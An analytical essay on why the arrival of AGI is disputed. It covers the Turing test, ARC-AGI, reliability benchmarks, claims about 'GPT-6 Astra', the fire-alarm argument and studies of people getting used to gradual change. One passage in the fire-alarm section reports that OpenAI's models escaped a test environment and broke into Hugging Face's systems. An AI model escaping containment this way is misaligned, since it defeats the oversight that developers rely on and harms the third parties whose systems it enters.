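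The best reply is that the test was a poor proxy for intelligence, and the study's results support this. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They mostly could, since ELIZA won only 23% of its games. But GPT-4o, a vastly more capable model, won 21% without a persona, and a test of intelligence should separate the two. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

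The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Some of the most accurate judgments came from noticing that a witness didn't know something any AI would have known. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social skill as the human trait that is hardest for machines to imitate, because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. If so, the standard in the Turing test can move while its rules stay the same, because the judges' idea of what a machine sounds like changes.

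Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it. They don't think the models won by tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than a real person to win each game. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s that people are too easily fooled for the test to work, so those critics aren't changing their standard if they dismiss the result. People who did treat it as a test of intelligence now have a good reason to stop, provided they also stop citing machines' decades of failure as evidence that machines weren't intelligent.

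### ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), to go with the 2019 definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge is little help.

AI systems scored poorly on the test for years. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run it, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, using 172 times as much computing as a cheaper version of the same system. ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated", and said in the same announcement that a second version of the test would follow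 in 2025.

Some researchers questioned o3's pass because OpenAI had trained the model on ARC's public practice puzzles. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objected that a solver shouldn't need much specific training. Mitchell proposed testing whether such systems could handle variants of the puzzles, or the same concepts outside ARC. This is a good way to dispute a pass, because the results could show either side to be wrong.

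Version 2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on it, ARC Prize reported, and a system the firm Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. According to gus1365199, leading models took about a year to approach human level.

Version 3, which ARC Prize (2026) released on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. ARC Prize reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Six months after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

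The two setups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI had criticized the standard one in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the testing software deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the software also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarize the history when it grew too long, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The adapter Astra used to score 99.9% works in much the same way.

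The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* disputes the higher score, attributing it to the harness (the software around the model). The headline goes too far, because Astra is far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on either setup. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and most of that rise has to come from the newer model. With memory switched on, Sol got 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although these two runs used different sets of games.

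It is harder to say which score should count. The standard setup is the same for every developer, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. OpenAI began asking for different conditions after its models had done badly, whereas critics who move the goalposts raise the standard after a model does well. But OpenAI had a reason that doesn't depend on the score. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and weren't asked to work out the game afresh after each move. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so readers can follow either standard over time.

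gus1365199 considers the ARC-AGI series progressive in Lakatos's sense, because each version states what it measures and gives machines a fair chance to pass. ARC Prize also planned its revisions publicly. In March, when no model could yet score 1% on version 3, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that work on version 4 had begun and that version 5 was planned. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Since it never promised that passing one version would show that a machine had achieved AGI, it broke no promise by writing another.

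Some of its predictions also came true, and one clearly didn't. Models that grew only by training on more text did poorly on the original test, and one that reasoned at length before answering did well. But ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. To get a human baseline, it had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This matters for Chollet's theory because moves are a measure of experience, and Astra learned from less of it than people did. A sceptic can still object that the count of moves leaves out everything Astra absorbed in training. ARC Prize reported its failed prediction plainly, as Lakatos would have wanted.

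The rule for when to stop is a better reason to call it a retreat. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He stated this standard in advance, but it has no date and depends on how hard the designers look. As long as they keep finding gaps, however small, AGI has not arrived under this rule. Anyone who follows only the latest version would have heard in 2020, in early 2025 and in March 2026 that people find the test easy and machines fail it.

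The time each version lasted is more informative than the current score. Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 about one year, and version 3 six months. The designers chose each new test because current models did badly at it, which made low opening scores almost certain but didn't guarantee that each version would last less time than the one before.

ARC Prize may also be about to change its standard. For the next generation of tests, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Neither is easy for ordinary people. If version 4 tests them, it may be a useful benchmark, but a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks basic human abilities, and the stopping rule would need rewriting.

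### Reliability and Humanity's First Exam

Sceptics can point out that models still get easy things wrong, which is a good argument that doesn't depend on finding new abilities that machines lack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

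The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. But they averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

Someone who said in advance that understanding a task means getting it right every time, however it is worded, can cite these results to deny that the models understand. They haven't changed their standard, and the usual benchmark scores never measured it. Unreliability is also a sound practical concern. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

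Two features of the exam weaken the case a little. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that a wrong answer would look absurd, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Much of the drop from 97% to 86% also comes from counting the same rare mistakes more strictly, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

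Unreliability also makes failures less informative. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on reworded questions from standard benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved, but it also solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had originally failed. A sceptic who says that one success could be luck therefore has to allow that one failure could be bad luck. Still, rewording overturned more successes (about 16% of all the problems) than failures (about 4%), because the models on average had solved about 94% of the problems as originally worded.

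The usual reply to the sceptic is that people would also fail a test of perfect reliability. The human scores on ARC-AGI support this. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and reached 100% only when their answers were combined. On version 2, "100%" meant that at least two testers had solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. On version 3, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, though OpenAI had an interest in a low figure. In each case, a group's perfect score is set against the score of a single model. Kelly and colleagues likewise chose tasks that "a majority of humans can complete", so many people may be unable to complete them.

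So a fair test of reliability would ask individual people the same repeated questions and compare their results with the models'. I expect people would lose some points, but that wouldn't fully answer the sceptic, because the models' errors aren't spread evenly like slips of attention. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Copies of a model also share the same weak spots, while tired clerks usually make different mistakes from one another. The defensible claim is that these models are worse at visual perception than their general ability would suggest. That is narrower than "they don't really understand", and a better model could refute it next year.

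How much reliability to demand depends on how the model is used. A model that reads air-defence radar for a government needs to be right every time, and 86% would be alarming. But a government looking for flaws in a rival's software can run a model thousands of times, check each result and keep the ones that work. The relevant score for that job is the one for succeeding at least once, and the best models already have 100% on it.

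## Why no agreed moment marks the arrival of AGI

People can usually agree on whether a system passed a benchmark because a benchmark has a scoring rule, but there is no such rule for AGI. When a company says its new model is AGI, a critic can accept every test result the company reports and still disagree that the term applies.

Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. A million grains of sand make a heap and one grain doesn't, but no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap. The term "AGI" is vague in this way because ability comes in degrees. It is also vague about which abilities count, so two people can agree on exactly how well a model writes, plans, sees and learns, and still disagree about which of these abilities AGI requires.

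Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination. For someone leaving Chicago, "the Bay Area" is specific enough, because the about 50 miles between San Francisco and San Jose hardly matter on a trip of some 2,000 miles. By the time the driver reaches Oakland, San Francisco is to the west and San Jose to the south, so the driver needs a more specific destination.

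Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the same argument in 2026, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s to contrast AGI with systems that each did one thing, such as filtering spam. Every version of AGI was then so far off that the differences didn't matter. AI has since become superhuman at some things while remaining poor at others, so it could satisfy one definition years before another. If its abilities had all grown together, as a child's do, it might have met the various definitions at about the same time.

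Toner thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by 2022, and suggests naming the specific change one means, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Toner still accepts "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, because it is distant enough to point in a clear direction. By the same reasoning, that term will also become less useful as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

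Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that people disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, as they do about AGI, and that such disagreement can be healthy because it reflects different values. They object to the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Nobody thought Deep Blue was AGI, and a machine that outdid everyone at everything would presumably qualify, so the disagreement is about systems between these two.

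### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that he and others at OpenAI used to imagine a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. Because AGI is a vague term, it is reasonable to give a rough period for its arrival rather than an exact date.

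Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. These interests don't make Huang wrong, but they are a reason to ask what he meant.

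Huang had given an earlier answer in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed that an AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). If Huang was right in March, AGI had arrived about six months before Astra did. In September he mentioned no test, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra might in theory build such a business, but that this was "a hypothetical" until someone saw it happen.

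The AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, responded on September 10. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either, though they have proposed many. The oldest on the society's list is Turing's imitation game. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee, so a model without a body can't attempt it.

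The society found direct evidence about Astra for only some of these proposals, and had to rely on earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof, which Astra then formalized and checked. Combining the best results of every AI system may suggest a general intelligence that no single system has.

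Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, a sceptic, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures are easy to find by searching for them, and they would rule out AGI only if AGI required matching people at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to treat both Brockman's claim and the claim that Astra falls short as unsupported.

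### One model under several definitions

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, and its test scores range from middling to very high. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands.

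Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes the "general" in AGI. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this view treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything put into words. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. By their definition Astra is AGI, but so were models released years earlier, so September 2026 did not mark its arrival.

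OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's scores don't show that it meets this definition, because they measure success at tasks, and a job also involves deciding which tasks to do and noticing when one has gone wrong. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd used a similar standard, whether one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and found it "clearly not reached" by the models of early 2026. Astra is better than those models, but someone would still have to show that it does most jobs better than people.

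Even the charter's fixed wording hasn't produced agreement. The policy writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the charter's definition, while Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed. The charter leaves open whether plumbing and nursing count as work that AI must do, and whether an AI outperforms a person if someone has to check its output. Johnson adds that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A country could therefore come closer to having AGI by changing its labour market.

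Another approach compares AI with a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) borrows a theory from human intelligence testing that divides general intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction and associative memory. Researchers can test a model on each ability, as psychologists test people. This is the most measurable of the definitions, and the paper uses it to rate GPT-4 and GPT-5. A rating of Astra would show which abilities it lacked, though people could still dispute how much each one should count.

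The critic Gary Marcus, who helped develop that definition, answered Huang with a different standard. He used a list of ten tasks that he and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

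Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several tasks on the list he wrote with Brundage look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It is right that the list is harder than the definition, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list before Astra existed, and nobody had shown that Astra met the definition, so Marcus didn't withdraw a standard after a machine had met it. The weakness is that he has endorsed both standards. A skeptic who does so can appeal to whichever one machines haven't met, just as an enthusiast can appeal to whichever one they have.

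ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra had beaten the typical tester on efficiency in ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, and "any skill" covers much more than that. ARC Prize therefore described Astra as meaningful progress and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, would set a stricter standard for efficiency, because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet first.

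Depending on the definition, Astra is an AGI that arrived several years after the first, has not been shown to be AGI, or is clearly not AGI. Most of these verdicts would stay the same even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. People who want to settle the matter with another benchmark often don't realize that they disagree about the definition. A new benchmark would help with the charter's or the psychologists' definition, where some of the facts are missing, but it couldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the first chatbots qualified.

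Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (rates after inflation), which don't depend on anyone's definition of AGI. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Annual growth of 10% would imply real rates near 10%. Astra's release hardly moved real rates. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall by a little over 0.1 percentage points on average when developers release a major model.

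Interest rates are useful evidence about what investors expect, but investors may be wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), argue that AI's effects depend on its slow spread through the economy, not on a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, interest rates would be a late sign of AGI and could stay low for years after AI had met most people's definitions of it.

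### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Disagreement about what AGI means matters little in practice until money depends on it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as an event that would change what each company owed the other. Press reports in 2024 said that the two companies had tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but it is a strange proxy for intelligence because a narrow product can be very profitable and a general one can lose money.

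In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

The panel dealt with an obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But the companies announced no test for the experts to apply, so the meaning of AGI stayed vague, and a panel of Agüera y Arcas, Marcus and Bach would still have disagreed. The 2030 limit was much easier to apply, because nobody can dispute whether a date has passed.

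In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger from their agreement. In Brockman's Stratechery interview, the interviewer remarked that the definition was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement". About five months before Brockman announced the AGI era, such a statement could have set off a review with billions of dollars at stake. We can't know whether he would have spoken as freely with the trigger in place.

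OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly before the launch that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that declaring it would have no significance. By then, that was largely true under the contract. Walsh replied that the term still matters to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. If so, OpenAI still benefits commercially from the term but no longer has the obligation that came with it. The two partners had good lawyers and a shared interest in avoiding a court case, yet they chose not to rely on the threshold. That is a bad sign for any government that plans to act once a rival reaches AGI.

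### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that no event will take the place of an agreed definition by making the danger from AI obvious to everyone. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room.

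Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone and 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Of eight groups of three real participants, three (38%) reported it. In the other five nobody did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each member of a group had been as likely to report it as a lone student, and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups.

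Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person acts calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees them acting calm too. A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. This works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire.

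Yudkowsky argues that AI progress will only ever give ambiguous signs that AGI is near. Someone can always reply to an advance by saying that the task turned out to be easier than it looked. The reply is often right, because machines tend to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated. People also can't rely on experts to foresee major developments. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone waiting for an undeniable sign before working on the dangers of AGI would wait too long.

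The Astra episode largely fits this argument. OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, its main chip supplier, both said that AGI had arrived, and within days people were arguing about the definition of AGI and Nvidia's share price.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with Yudkowsky that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but thinks the fire alarm is a bad model of how they overcome it. Even real alarms often fail to work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people waited through an alarm until someone in a vest told them to go. Two films don't establish how often this happens, but they show that an alarm doesn't always get people to act.

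Grace suggests that fire alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people, make an unpleasant noise, and, in schools and dormitories, signal that the authorities expect everyone to leave. They also provide evidence that doesn't depend on one person's judgment, so a nervous person can point to the alarm rather than argue that they smell smoke. Most of these effects come in degrees. In 2021, "Have you seen GPT-3?" was a better way to raise concerns about AI than "AI seems scary to me", and it didn't have to convince everyone at once.

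People have also acted on many risks without a single moment that settled the matter. A few scientists' worries about early experiments with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, led to the Asilomar conference on how to do such work safely, although other scientists objected until the end. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the evidence in 1976, but the academy was responding to people who were already worried. Grace's nearest example of an alarm is Hiroshima, and even that didn't produce an agreed response, since Japan hadn't surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

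These cases show that people can respond to a risk without a single alarm. They are weaker evidence of how often people do so, because risks that everyone ignored until too late are less likely to come to mind as examples of caution. Grace concedes that the usual process of gathering evidence, arguing and letting braver people speak first "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Events in 2026 give Grace's side some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that concern about the pace of AI grew louder afterwards, and OpenAI delayed Astra to add safeguards, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter that month asking the US government to pace AI development. On the day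 that Huang announced AGI, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. None of these events required agreement that any model was AGI.

The remaining disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace is mostly about time. Partial signals can work if people have long enough to notice them, argue and act. Governments took 11 years after the academy's report on ozone to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built to expose what machines still couldn't do, lasted six months.

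## How people get used to gradual gains

Grace's answer to the fire alarm argument depends on people noticing partial signals as they arrive, but steady signals are easy to overlook. Normalization is the loss of surprise at a familiar gain while every stated standard stays the same. It happens when people compare each gain with the one before. If the gains are all about the same size, none stands out, however much they add up to.

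Normalization is easy to confuse with moving the goalposts because both leave a person unimpressed. Suppose an official says in January that it would be a serious development if a rival's AI could do eight hours of skilled work. In August a model does it, and the official now says that the tests were too tidy and that the serious threshold is a full week. The official has moved the goalposts, and anyone can show this by comparing the two statements.

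The other official still agrees that eight hours is serious. But the rival's models had reached six hours in June and seven in July, so the official gives the August result one line near the end of a briefing. The official's statements are consistent, but the amount of attention has changed, and nobody wrote down in January how much attention eight hours would deserve. The same person can also both pay less attention and give up the threshold, since a threshold is easier to give up when it no longer feels high.

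It isn't always a mistake to stop being surprised. Surprise is roughly the gap between what happened and what someone expected, so a person who correctly forecast a result should feel none. But it is a mistake to treat a result as unimportant because it was unsurprising. A flood can still damage a town when a hydrologist has predicted it.

Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, objected that people who judged the leap from GPT-4 were ignoring the gains that GPT-4o and the reasoning models had already brought. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* said that progress on tests "has felt slowed for a while" because releases were frequent and each step was smaller. The research institute Epoch AI compared GPT-5 directly with GPT-4 and found dramatic gains, as it also did for GPT-4 over GPT-3. The two leaps are hard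 to compare because Epoch used whichever benchmarks people cared about at the time.

Comparing GPT-5 with the model released a few months earlier was sensible for deciding whether to switch, but it was a poor way to judge whether AI progress was slowing, because more frequent releases make each step smaller even if the pace stays the same. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4. From GPT-4's release to April 2026, the length of task that AI could do doubled eight times, from about four minutes to 17 hours. If that increase had been spread equally over twenty successive models, each would have handled tasks only about 32% longer than the one before.

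### Heuer's drawings

In articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, Richards Heuer discussed how gradual change escapes notice. The articles are collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Its chapter *Perception* describes a series of drawings, devised by Gerald Fisher in 1967, that changes almost imperceptibly from a man into a woman.

People who see only a drawing from the middle of the series are equally likely to see a man or a woman. Those who look through the whole series one drawing at a time are biased by where they start. If they begin with the man, they keep seeing a man long after someone who looked at only that drawing would see a woman, and the reverse happens if they begin with the woman.

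Heuer writes that "new information is assimilated to existing images": people fit what they learn into the picture they already have. Heuer infers that this is why gradual change often goes unnoticed. It would also explain why an analyst new to a country or topic may see something that colleagues with ten years' experience have missed. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, Heuer adds that the tendency is stronger when the information is ambiguous, and when people are confident of their picture or committed to it.

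Heuer thinks expectations matter more than wishes here, and that wishful thinking may not be a real tendency. If that is right, officials can overlook a rival's progress without wanting the rival to fail. Tesler's explanation of the AI effect, by contrast, depends on people wanting to protect their pride.

Someone who looks only at the last drawing in the series correctly sees a woman, but doesn't know that the series began with a man. A new analyst might likewise judge a rival's present abilities well but have little sense of how quickly the rival acquired them. After a year in the job, the new analyst will also have an established view to defend.

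Heuer warned that cognitive psychologists might find the book oversimplified, and the step from drawings to intelligence work is an analogy. A drawing can look like either a man or a woman, but nobody would misread "12 hours" on a chart as "2 hours". An analyst who fitted that number into an old view would instead misjudge what it means, perhaps by still thinking of the rival as a country that copies other people's models.

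Recent experiments support the basic finding that people can miss gradual changes. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed people a cartoon living room in which the couch slowly changed colour for up to 40 seconds. Of 198 viewers, 78% didn't notice any change. When asked to pick the couch's current colour, they tended to choose an earlier one, and the error grew as the colour moved further from the original. People who watched for the full 40 seconds typically chose the colour from about 27 seconds before.

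In another version, the couch turned into a boat just as the question appeared, while the colour kept changing as planned. The average error fell from about 18 degrees on the colour wheel to about 6, so viewers seem to have carried over the past colour much more when the object stayed the same. Knowing about the change didn't fully prevent the error, since 12 volunteers who did the task repeatedly in a laboratory still leaned towards the past. All of this took place within seconds, so it may not apply to governments, which follow a rival for years.

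### Getting used to unusual weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied a slower change in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019). They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those that mentioned the weather. They then compared each county's weekly count with the county's temperatures that week and in earlier years.

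Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather during an unusually cold week in a cold season. In places where the same weeks had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, the extra posts had disappeared. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving most weight to the more recent part of that period. The extra posts about unusual heat faded even faster, though the researchers had less data on heat and those estimates are less precise.

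People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted and the temperature no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on weather that affected them as much as before.

A little algebra shows why a moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose people's idea of normal is an average of past temperatures, and the average age of those temperatures is L years. If the climate warms steadily by r degrees a year, then:

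felt anomaly = current temperature − remembered normal = r × L

With r = 0.05 and L = 4, the weather always feels 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, whether the total warming is half a degree or five degrees. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation on 40 simulations of a century of high emissions. The felt anomaly stayed only slightly above zero, and in 26% of years, on average, the weather was cooler than people would have come to expect.

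The same calculation is a reason to doubt that the finding applies to AI. If abilities grow tenfold a year and people's idea of normal is two years old, today's model is 100 times better than they expect, and they should be constantly astonished. To get used to growth that fast, people must update their expectations within months. Perhaps they do, since they hear about new models far more often than they live through a cold winter, but we can't tell from Moore and colleagues' data.

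Their measure is also imperfect for weather, because people can notice a cold week without posting about it. The posts cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different histories rather than following the same people over time. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. If AI is similar, an incident such as the July break-in at Hugging Face should hold people's attention longer than a rising score.

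### Blue dots

People can also keep using the same word while changing what they apply it to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students who saw a steady mixture hardly changed their judgments.

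The effect appeared even in students who knew that blue dots would become rarer, and in students whom the researchers told to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the shift smaller but didn't remove it. The researchers found the same pattern when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer.

People usually cite the study by Levari and colleagues as evidence that a concept expands when examples of it become rare, and the researchers suggest that this helps explain why people think social problems never improve. Impressive AI results are becoming more common, so the effect could explain why people get used to them only if it also works in reverse and people's idea of "impressive" narrows.

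Levari and colleagues tested an increase in one experiment. The share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call a given dot blue. Concepts therefore seem to shrink when examples become more common and expand when they become rarer, but the evidence for shrinking is much thinner. It comes from 22 students looking at dots, and the experiments with faces and research proposals tested only a decrease.

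The better-supported direction may matter for AI too, because failures are becoming rarer. People may begin to count small slips they would have ignored in 2023 as failures, and so feel that AI fails about as often as before. Nobody in these experiments judged AI, so this is a guess. If it is right, the two shifts would reinforce each other, because people would count fewer results as advances and more as failures.

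Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found a limit to this effect in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They repeated the dot experiment with 51 people online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When they learned after each answer whether they had been right, they called fewer of those dots blue.

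Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "not blue" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious. They didn't test an increase in blue dots, so it is unclear whether feedback would also stop a concept from shrinking. Still, the direction of the shift depends on what people can learn about their mistakes. An analyst who calls a rival's new model unimportant may not find out for years whether that was right.

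### Yes-or-no data

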